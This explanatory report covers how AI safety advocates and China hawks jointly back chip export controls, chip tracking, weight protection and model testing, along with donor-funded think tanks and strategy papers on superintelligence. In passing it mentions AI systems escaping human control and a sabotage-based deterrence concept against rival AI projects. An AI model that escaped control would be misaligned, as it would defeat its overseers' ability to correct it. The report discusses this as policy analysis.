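# Alliances between AI safety advocates and China hawks

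## AI safety advocates, China hawks and the measures they share

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whoever builds it. China hawks are politicians and analysts who see China's government as the chief threat to the United States and want to limit its power. In the past few years, members of both camps have often asked the US government for the same four measures: limits on the export of AI chips, checks on where exported chips end up, protection of AI models against theft, and government testing of the most capable models.

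The alliance between AI safety advocates and China hawks is a loose one. It consists mostly of bills that both camps support and a common opponent, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips. Still, by December 2025 reporters treated the two as one side. TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, a Bloomberg story about a chip measure that Congress had just dropped, described a lobbying fight that "pitted China hawks and AI safety advocates against Nvidia" and the rest of the industry.

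### Who is in each camp

Three groups represent the safety side in most fights over chips. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a Washington non-profit led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco research group that organised a one-sentence public statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode began in 2020 as a student organisation and later co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, which the governor vetoed in 2024. All three also want rules unrelated to China for American AI companies, and support for such rules is the best test of whether a group belongs on the safety side.

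In fights over chips, though, AI safety advocates often sound like China hawks. *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026), a November Reuters story in The Straits Times, quoted ARI's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie. He said it would be damaging for the White House to back Nvidia against Congress over "restricting Chinese access to chips". The quoted remarks give no sign that ARI worries about AI itself. This is an example of security framing, which means arguing for an AI safety measure on the ground that it protects the country from a foreign rival.

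In the same story, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called for some of the same legislation in a joint statement with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Banks and Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, are the two senators who matter most on the hawks' side. Cotton wrote a bill to track exported chips. The hawks' base in the House is the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, which was set up in 2023 and is chaired by John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican. It can investigate and hold hearings, but it cannot send bills to the floor. The hawks outside Congress include FDD Action, the lobbying affiliate of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank with a hard line on China and Iran.

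China hawks see AI as a race and fear that the wrong country will win it. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the select committee's top Democrat, told the news site Semafor that the Chinese Communist Party wants the best AI chips for its military, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) also reports that he and Moolenaar had jointly pressed the Commerce Department for tighter export rules. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026) reports that Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, a witness before the same committee in April 2026, compared chip sales to China with "selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race".

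Several of the groups that appear alongside safety advocates and China hawks fit neither description. The Institute for Progress is a think tank that wants faster science and more building. Its staff have argued against selling Nvidia's best chips to China, but it also published Winter-Levy's *America's AI Exports Program* (2026), which recommends ways to get American AI into other countries. American Compass is a conservative economics group focused mainly on American industry and workers. It praised one chip bill as "how America First policy looks", a line quoted in Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), a primer for the legal site Lawfare. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in favour of the controls, counts protectionists as a group of supporters separate from hawks and safety researchers, and American Compass is probably closest to that group.

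Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warns of catastrophe from AI and has likened selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers who need those chips, and Khawam points out that AI developers and chipmakers have opposite commercial interests in these sales. Anthropic's safety reasons for opposing the sales may well be sincere, but they are hard to separate from its commercial ones.

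### Compute, chips and the office that controls them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips. American firms, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with equipment from a handful of American, Japanese and Dutch suppliers. China can design its own chips but can't yet make as many good ones as its AI companies want. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese rival.

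Both camps focus on chips because so few companies control the supply that a government can hope to control it too. Data, talent and ideas are much harder to control.

Three Nvidia products come up repeatedly. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to fall just below the limits in the American export rules. The H200 is a much stronger chip that Nvidia did not tailor to those limits, and Blackwell is the generation after it. According to Nvidia's specifications, in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the H20 performs about 148 trillion operations a second, the H200 about 990 trillion (nearly seven times as many), and the B200, a standard Blackwell chip, about 2,250 trillion (about fifteen times as many as the H20).

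The three chips are much closer in memory speed, at roughly 4, 4.8 and 8 terabytes a second, and running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training a frontier model but a respectable one for serving it to users, so people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about how much an H20 sale matters.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, the rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a licence to do so. BIS sets performance thresholds for AI chips, and a company that wants to ship a chip above them to China must apply for a licence. BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. It rejects nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial", while applicants have a real chance of approval under "case-by-case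 review". In January 2026 BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip from presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

BIS regulations already cover software and unpublished technical data as well as hardware, as Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains. In January 2025 the Biden administration proposed extending them to model weights, according to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

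### One measure, two reasons

The motives differ for every one of the shared measures.

| Measure | Why an AI safety advocate wants it | Why a China hawk wants it |
|---|---|---|
| **Export controls** on AI chips and the machines that make them | With fewer developers able to train the most capable models, there are fewer rivals in a race and fewer companies for governments to restrain. | Without enough compute, China's army, security services and companies fall further behind America's. |
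| **Chip security**: location verification, meaning checks that a chip is where its buyer says it is, and reports when it is not | No government can limit dangerous training, at home or by treaty, until it knows who holds large numbers of chips. | Smugglers find it harder to move restricted chips to China through third countries. |
| **Weight protection**: stronger defences at AI companies against spies and hackers | A thief can strip the safeguards from a stolen model, and nobody can call the copies back. | China could take in one theft what American companies spent billions of dollars to build. |
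| **Government testing** of frontier AI models | Someone other than the developer looks for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or a tendency to escape human control. | Officials learn what American models could do in an enemy's hands, and how good or how compromised Chinese models are. |

If a smuggler moves a crate of Blackwell chips from Malaysia to Shenzhen, a China hawk objects because the chips are now in China. A safety advocate objects because an unknown developer is now training an unknown model without supervision, and would object in much the same way if the chips had gone to a careless company in Texas. A law that makes exporters track their chips satisfies both, at least while the shipments that worry them are going to China.

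Winter-Levy (2024) found both motives when he interviewed companies, officials and academics for *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. Both lead to what he calls a "strategy of control", which would keep the best chips and models within a small group of allies. Its national security supporters want to preserve America's lead and keep model weights away from foreign spies. Its safety supporters argue that two countries racing for advanced AI already have reason to cut corners, and that with three or four in the race, everyone would have less room for testing and guardrails.

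He also describes supporters of a "strategy of leverage", who would rather trade access to American chips for concessions than withhold the chips. Some of them promote international standards for AI safety, so not all safety advocates support export controls.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety* raises a question that supporters of a shared bill can leave unsettled, which is who gets to control powerful AI. Many people can agree that it would be safer in fewer hands, but they agree much less about whose. The essay criticizes American safety researchers for tending to assume, without noticing, that America should have control. For China hawks, American control is the purpose of the policy.

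### Why everything ends up in the defence bill

BIS belongs to the executive branch, so a president who wants to sell more chips can have it relax the rules. Supporters of tighter controls then have to ask Congress for a law.

That route is long. A member introduces a bill, and the leadership refers it to a committee, which for export controls is usually Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate. The committee can amend the bill and vote to send it on, but committees ignore most bills. If the bill gets through committee, the majority's leaders decide whether it gets floor time in the House, while in the Senate most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it or two thirds of each chamber must override his veto. Any bill still waiting when a two-year Congress ends dies. The present Congress ends in early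 January 2027, when, as MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation* notes, Democrats take control of both houses.

A big committee vote therefore proves less than it seems to. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of Cotton's chip-tracking bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but the bill was still not law at the start of December.

Members can get round the queue by attaching a bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The armed services committees of the two chambers each write a version, members try to attach other measures, and negotiators settle a final text. In the Senate, many of these measures are added through a manager's amendment, a bundle of additions that the committee's leaders have agreed to accept. Roll Call's *AI export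 controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included Cotton's bill in the bundle for 2027.

Attaching a chip measure to the defence budget helps because a president will find it hard to veto the whole budget over one section. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Donald Trump wants the defence money, so he will have to sign almost anything that comes with it. But this only helps a measure that is still in the final text. Negotiators can quietly leave one out, as they did with a chip provision in December 2025 after lobbying by Nvidia and the White House.

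### The opponents, and the critics

Nvidia is the opponent that congressional staff mention first. Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers belong to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that has urged Congress to keep the chip bills out of the NDAA. The chipmakers' most important ally in government was David Sacks, the White House "AI and crypto czar" during the chip fights of 2025 and early 2026. The opponents' main argument is that America does better when Chinese AI runs on American chips than when a ban sends the customers, and their money, to Huawei. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the argument in general terms on December 3, 2026, when he told the Senate Banking Committee that the country is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

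Other critics, some of whom work on AI safety, make three objections to the alliance itself rather than to the measures.

One concern is that the alliance intensifies the race with China. A politician who hears that AI safety means staying ahead of China may remember only the second half. Safety advocates would then be helping to worsen the race dynamics they fear, in which rivals feel pressure to cut safety work because the other might get there first.

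Another is that it harms cooperation. Addressing some dangers from AI may require an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and Chinese officials and researchers have little reason to trust a safety movement that campaigns to deny their country chips. Zilan Qian makes this case in an essay against calling export controls "AI safety". *Export Controls Are AI Safety* is a reply to that essay. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that the Chinese embassy responded to the bills in July 2026 by demanding that the United States stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

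The last charge is that safety advocates let hawks set the agenda. Hawks have the committee chairs and the votes, so they can keep measures that hurt China and drop those that would restrain American companies. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that something like this happened, with a concern in 2021 and 2022 about anyone misusing advanced AI turning into a concern about China by October 2022, when Washington introduced its first sweeping chip controls.

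## Donor-funded think tanks and the chip controls of October 2022

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that would advise Washington on AI and national security. Most of the foundation's money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first sweeping controls on AI chip exports to China, former CSET staff were working in the White House.

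Critics on the left, and more recently on the right, say that a few rich people with odd ideas about AI bought influence over American policy. The grants and the jobs are publicly documented, but their influence on policy is mostly inferred. That influence seems to have been meaningful but smaller than that of the other causes of the controls.

### Who paid for what

Open Philanthropy is close to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them rank catastrophe from AI among the world's worst problems. The foundation filed the CSET grant under risks from advanced AI. On its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, it reasoned that governments would eventually make large decisions about AI and would make better ones with good advisers.

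Much of the case rested on Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and sat on an AI commission that Congress had created. He had also worked for years in global health, and the foundation considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. His founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former Pentagon cyber planner and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy itself.

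The foundation also wrote, strangely in light of what followed, that people in national security too often mistake technological superiority for security. Superiority does nothing to prevent accidents, and the "single-minded pursuit" of it could make arms races and other dangers from AI much worse. The foundation hoped better-informed officials would take those dangers seriously.

CSET received another $8 million in January 2021, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support*, and $38.9 million that August, according to Open Philanthropy. These grants brought the total to about $102 million. CSET had other donors, such as the Hewlett Foundation, but none gave close to that much.

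Matheny later became head of RAND, a much older and larger think tank with deep ties to the Pentagon. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reports that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants as he saw fit.

The foundation's third route into government was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy helped to create in 2022 with nearly $3 million. Horizon trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find one- or two-year placements in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I*. A 1970 law lets a non-profit pay the salary of someone working in a government office. By October 2023, Politico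 had counted more than a dozen AI fellows. Some worked for senators writing AI legislation, and others worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments.

### The idea: starve the factories, sell the chips

CSET's researchers published a good deal about China, some of it reassuring. An early paper found that Beijing was spending much less on AI research than many people in Washington assumed. The work most relevant to the October 2022 controls is a series of papers on computer chips by Saif Khan and several co-authors.

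*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020), a short paper from April 2020, makes the argument most clearly. A leading chip factory cost more than $10 billion, and manufacturing equipment accounted for up to 80% of that. Companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the equipment market, and Chinese companies about 2%. A single Dutch firm, ASML, made the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits. Khan and Flynn argued that if the three governments blocked equipment sales, China would find it nearly impossible to build or keep advanced factories. They estimated that China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3% to 0.2%.

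They then recommended that the democracies keep selling finished chips to China for peaceful commercial use, though the October 2022 controls would later restrict some of these sales. Continued sales would give Chinese customers less reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers and keep China dependent on imports. The democracies could use that dependence to deny chips specifically to China's army and surveillance agencies.

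Khan and Flynn frame the issue almost entirely in terms of security, writing about hypersonic missiles, nuclear weapons design and surveillance. They never mention that an AI system might escape human control, although CSET's funders worried about this risk. Khan comes a little closer in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021), where he argues that allied control over chips would help to ensure that AI is developed "safely and ethically", and mentions the danger that China might start arms races.

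The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny sat, also supported tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes the commission's 2021 report as a lasting influence on policy. The commissioners also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI.

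Matheny joined the Biden White House in 2021 and oversaw policy on technology and national security until he left for RAND in the summer of 2022. Khan joined the National Security Council in the spring of 2021. Ben Buchanan, one of CSET's first fellows, also took a White House job.

### What the rules of 7 October restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two rules on 7 October 2022. The relevant one, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers AI chips, supercomputers, and the equipment and expertise that go into chip factories. Gregory Allen explains how the parts fit together in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The table combines the rule's thresholds with Allen's figures for factories.

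| What the rules covered | Where the line fell |
|---|---|
| AI chips | Links to other chips that carry 600 gigabytes a second or more, **and** a processing score of 4,800 or more |
| Supercomputers | 100 petaflops or more at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet |
| Factories for logic chips, which do the calculating | Circuits of the 16-nanometre generation or smaller |
| Factories for DRAM, short-term memory | 18 nanometres or smaller |
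| Factories for NAND, long-term memory | 128 layers or more |

A chip's processing score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for training AI at the time, could do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. This gave it a score of 4,992, just over the threshold, and its links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and 41,600 cubic feet is a little under half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool.

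A chip had to meet both conditions before BIS required a licence. According to Allen, the aim was to catch chips that work together by the thousand in data centres and leave alone those in games consoles. The double test also meant that Nvidia could soon offer Chinese customers the A800 without a licence, because it did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes a second. BIS dropped the link test a year later.

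BIS used the foreign direct product rule to extend the chip limit to foreign-made chips. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American software or equipment. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so the limit applied almost everywhere, and Chinese companies could not get round it by ordering their own designs from a factory in Taiwan. BIS applied the rule to more kinds of foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on a government blacklist, including supercomputing centres and the AI company SenseTime.

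China's factories faced similar restrictions. American suppliers needed a licence to sell them advanced equipment, and American engineers needed one to help maintain it. BIS would presume denial in most cases, with exceptions for plants in China owned by companies from the United States or friendly countries. Allen described the overall policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, and he thought Washington now wanted to shut that production line down.

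In its explanation of the rule, BIS wrote that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear weapons, improve military planning and watch its own citizens. It presented AI as a means to those ends. The rule covered the hardware that AI safety advocates would want controlled, but BIS gave none of their reasons for controlling it.

### How much did the funders cause?

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, called longtermists "key players" in Biden's decision to impose the controls. Longtermists hold that protecting people in the far future is a leading moral priority, and many of them are effective altruists. A second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), went further and said the bans had every appearance of being "carefully directed" by CSET.

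Jacobin has a point about equipment. Khan proposed in print that the United States should presumptively deny export licenses for advanced chipmaking tools, then joined the National Security Council and was working there when the government adopted much the same policy. This seems unlikely to be a coincidence. At the least, CSET had publicly identified the chokepoints, and some of the few people who understood them now worked in government.

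The chip half of the rules fits the theory less well. Khan had advised Washington to "broadly permit" commercial chip sales and to avoid acting alone where China could buy elsewhere. The Biden administration cut off high-end AI chips for every buyer in China, and it acted without its allies, although it had consulted them. (Khan might have replied that nobody else sold comparable AI chips, so acting alone was safe.)

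CSIS gives a reason for the harder line that has little to do with philanthropy. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its best processors to Chinese military research centres, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university kept getting them through shell companies and built new supercomputers with them. Officials concluded that they could not allow sales to Chinese companies and still keep the chips from the Chinese army.

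Many of the tools used in the controls also predated CSET's influence. The first Trump administration blacklisted Huawei in 2019, and the next year it used the foreign direct product rule to stop factories abroad from making chips for Huawei's design arm. Allen calls the 2022 enforcement methods very similar. The Dutch government, under American pressure, had declined to renew ASML's licence to ship its most advanced machine to China before Khan and Flynn published their paper, in which they praised the decision as a "commendable start".

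Washington's fear of Chinese AI did not depend on foundations either. In 2017 Beijing announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American politicians, companies and generals had been talking about a race ever since. Transformer recounts that Mark Zuckerberg used the threat of Chinese competitors to argue against regulation in Senate testimony in 2018. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), both parties in Congress cheered the 2022 controls and Republicans wanted more of them, even as China began to withhold critical minerals in return.

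The officials in charge gave their own reasons for the controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech on 16 September 2022 that America should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. BIS cited that speech when it briefed the public on the rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). Alan Estevez, who ran BIS at the time, had spent most of his career at the Defense Department. In The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (2026), he said the controls were necessary because AI would drive the future of military operations.

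These causes are hard to separate completely, because Sullivan's own staff included people from CSET, who may have helped form the views he expressed. But some version of the controls would likely have come without them. CSET more plausibly influenced the design, especially the attention to equipment. Showing more than that would require drafts, memos or testimony from the people who chose the thresholds, while Jacobin relies on careers and publications.

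Most of the rest of the network was active too late to have shaped the October 2022 controls. Open Philanthropy made its two large RAND grants the following spring, and Horizon was barely running at the time. There is better evidence of influence from a year later. At an internal RAND meeting in October 2023, Matheny said that the organisation's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. "Informed" may mean only a small influence, and the head of a think tank has reason to overstate his staff's impact, but Matheny is the central figure in this story and he directly claimed that RAND's work had influenced export controls.

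### The fellows and their defenders

Politico's 2023 investigation is often mentioned alongside Jacobin's, but it focused mainly on critics' concerns about domestic AI policy. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that a fixation on extinction would distract Congress from biased and unreliable systems already in use. She and others also feared that Open Philanthropy's allies would secure licensing rules that only rich companies could meet. The foundation had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic.

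Politico reported that in April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed proposal for AI licences to a group of philanthropists. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he asked the philanthropists to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the proposal was not yet final, and said that strict rules stop any funder from affecting RAND's findings.

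CSET's spokeswoman said the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said many of its grantees did not share its fears about catastrophe, and that it was misguided to think money motivated its funders or grantees. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said the fellowship served no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. However, Politico had found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

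Even if all of these replies are true, the donors could still have had considerable influence, because a foundation that chooses the right people has no need to tell them what to write. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it was backing CSET largely because of who Matheny was and what he worried about. Several ethics specialists told Politico that fellows should disclose who pays them and avoid subjects in which their funders have an interest, a narrower standard that is easier to judge than donor influence.

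### What safety-minded people thought at the time

Many effective altruists were uneasy about the controls, which is not what one might expect if they had directed them. In *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum a week after the announcement, poppinfresh (2022) expressed surprise at how strong the rules were and how little anyone had discussed their wider effects. Poppinfresh was unsure whether the rules would delay Chinese AI by years or by decades, whether they made war more likely, and how they would affect cooperation on pandemics and other shared dangers.

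In the replies, Wei Dai, a well-known writer on AI risk, was impressed that somebody in the government had designed a policy to hit China's AI and chip industries hard with little damage elsewhere. A commenter called aogara thought the rules would slow Chinese AI by a few years, which was good because OpenAI and DeepMind at least took extinction seriously. But aogara also thought Washington was giving up leverage, since it could no longer offer China chips in exchange for safety standards. The commenter connected the policy with Tom Cotton's plan to "Beat China" through economic separation, and thought it raised the risk of war.

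Another user, ofer, asked for evidence that Beijing cared less about AI catastrophe than Washington did, and pointed out that a Beijing research institute had called for work on the risks of superintelligence in 2019. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught at a Chinese university, thought the controls signalled to China that it was in an arms race and would encourage it to invest more. Thomas Kwa replied to a sceptic that fewer competitors and more conflict would affect safety in opposite directions.

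There were also doubts about the supposed motive. Charles He thought it very unlikely that fear of transformative AI, as the forum used the term, had even partly motivated the administration. aogara was disappointed that Schmidt's commission, which included Matheny, had left existential risk out of its report.

A comment thread is a poor sample, and a handful of officials could have acted on AI risk without posting about it on a web forum. But the thread does show that safety advocates themselves raised the main objections to the alliance within the first week.

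### The same story, told from the right

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and now worked with several large donors, having previously served mostly Moskovitz and Tuna. Horizon has also grown. The Examiner reports that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, and that Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The conservative Heritage Foundation has also taken Horizon fellows.

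Some Horizon fellows have worked on chips. One supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at BIS. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks also had a Horizon fellow in his office before he introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority for the best chips. His staff did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on it. Horizon said that it takes no policy positions and that the host office decides what a fellow does. Any influence the fellow had on the bill is again a guess, and Banks needed little persuading about China.

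Conservative critics had picked up the funding story early. The Daily Caller News Foundation retold Politico's report as a story about a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation, and the profile site InfluenceWatch describes Coefficient Giving as "left-of-center". The grants are largely the ones Jacobin wrote about, but Jacobin accused the donors of making America too hostile to China, while the conservative critics object that a cause Republican hawks regard as their own may have come from liberal donors who want to regulate AI. That suggestion is awkward for a senator like Banks and useful to anyone who wants to sell more chips.

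Open Philanthropy has also funded people who dislike the idea of a race. Transformer's 2026 article calls the race story exaggerated and harmful to cooperation, and names Open Philanthropy as a funder of two of the think tanks that shaped Biden's approach. Its author discloses that the foundation, under its new name, is Transformer's main funder.

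## Two strategy papers on superintelligence, and whether security language speeds the race

The official case for the October 2022 chip controls left out the danger of losing control of AI, but two later papers linked that danger to the rivalry with China. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays whose chapter on China is titled "The Free World Must Prevail." In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

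Both papers are about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than the best humans at almost all intellectual work. They differ on whether America should try to reach it well ahead of everyone else.

### Aschenbrenner: win first, then offer a deal

Aschenbrenner's argument begins with military power. He reasons that a country with superintelligence could run billions of automated scientists and engineers and fit decades of weapons research into a few years. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large a military advantage, and might even let the leading country destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could fire them.

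He then argues that China can compete. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100. In a decade, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and the largest data centres will need enormous amounts of power. American companies had better algorithms, but he thought they guarded them so badly that Chinese spies could steal them. He had already made this complaint inside OpenAI.

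Aschenbrenner fears that if Beijing won the race to superintelligence, its dictatorship could last indefinitely. Its rulers could staff the army and the police with obedient machines and stop worrying about coups and revolts, to which every earlier dictatorship has been vulnerable.

Aschenbrenner links safety to the length of a country's lead. At some point AI systems may improve their successors so quickly that developers need to stop for six months, or move much of their compute to alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. He thinks a country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do this, but a country two months ahead would never dare.

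He considers a safety treaty "fanciful" in the early stages. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their arsenals because each would still have thousands of warheads, so neither could gain a decisive edge by cheating. With superintelligence, a few months of secret work might be enough to win, and both governments would know it. He argues that America should secure its AI companies, build its data centres at home and get clearly ahead. It should then offer China a deal in which America promises not to interfere in Chinese affairs and shares the peaceful benefits, while China accepts safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

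Aschenbrenner's plan depends on China staying fairly calm while it loses the race. He concedes in a footnote that there will be a "big incentive" to disable an enemy's computing clusters before the enemy's lead becomes permanent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built their strategy around that incentive.

### Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: deterrence by sabotage

"Superintelligence Strategy" introduces the idea of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Suppose the United States makes an all-out attempt to build superintelligence. If it succeeds and keeps control of the system, China is at its mercy. If it loses control, China is in as much danger as everyone else. Beijing has a strong reason to stop the project in either case, and Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

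Governments have several ways to stop a rival's superintelligence project. They can spy on it to find out how far it has got, then secretly tamper with the model's training. If that fails, they can openly attack the data centres or their power supply, first by hacking and, as a last resort, with missiles. Large data centres are hard to hide or defend. "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if every government understands this, none will begin a project that its rivals would feel forced to wreck.

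MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, which is easy to notice. Under MAIM, governments have to act before a rival's project succeeds, so they must judge from the outside when it is close enough to justify acting. To make mistakes less likely, Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to agree on what counts as a threatening project, be open enough that others can recognise ordinary commercial AI, and put data centres far from cities. They deny urging anyone to attack. In a set of answers for experts, they say that *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a situation that "may soon exist between major powers", much as Cold War analysts described the nuclear one.

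The same reasoning leads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to reject a Manhattan Project for AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress, had recommended one in November 2024 to reach human-level AI first. They reply that China would notice a project of that size, and that its supporters assume Beijing would accept permanent inferiority. They think China would be more likely to respond with sabotage or a rival crash programme. On this view, a lead as large as the one Aschenbrenner wants would invite an attack.

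Even so, the two papers support several of the same policies. Aschenbrenner praises the American chip controls and wants much better protection for model weights. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track advanced chips, stop smuggling and protect weights, largely to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue groups. They also want America to make more of its own chips. A congressional office could use either paper to support a chip-tracking bill without noticing that the papers differ on what America should do with its advantage.

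*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about the catastrophic risks of an AI race, sees a benefit in MAIM because mutual deterrence should slow both sides rather than speed them up as a race does. But it warns of military escalation and doubts that deterrence could stop progress permanently. If AI companies learn to resist hackers and other saboteurs, missiles would be the only credible threat left, which would make deterrence "dangerously unstable". Better security at AI companies, which both safety advocates and China hawks want, could therefore undermine part of the plan.

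### Does a lead buy time?

The best argument for a lead, which doesn't depend on Aschenbrenner's predictions about war, is that it gives a developer time for safety tests. Two months of testing would put a developer with a one-month lead behind its rival, but a developer with a one-year lead would still be ten months ahead.

Dario Amodei made a version of this argument in 2025, when the host of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, asked how he could support export controls after warning about races. He said the two positions "aren't really opposed", because in an even race nothing would restrain either country. His company, Anthropic, has since published two scenarios for 2028, arguing for compute controls to give democracies a commanding lead and avoid a neck-and-neck race.

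Parrack (2026) works at Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, he estimates that America has about nine times as much AI compute as China but leads by only a few months in research. A leading American company has around 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. American developers could therefore spend twice as much compute on research as China does, extend their lead, and use the rest of their compute for safety, security and serving customers.

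Parrack also doubts that going slower would be much of a setback, since OpenAI had already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But his argument depends on the compute advantage lasting, and it is disputed whether chip limits hold back Chinese developers. It also depends on better security. He calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as Chinese companies could make up much of it by stealing weights or by distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

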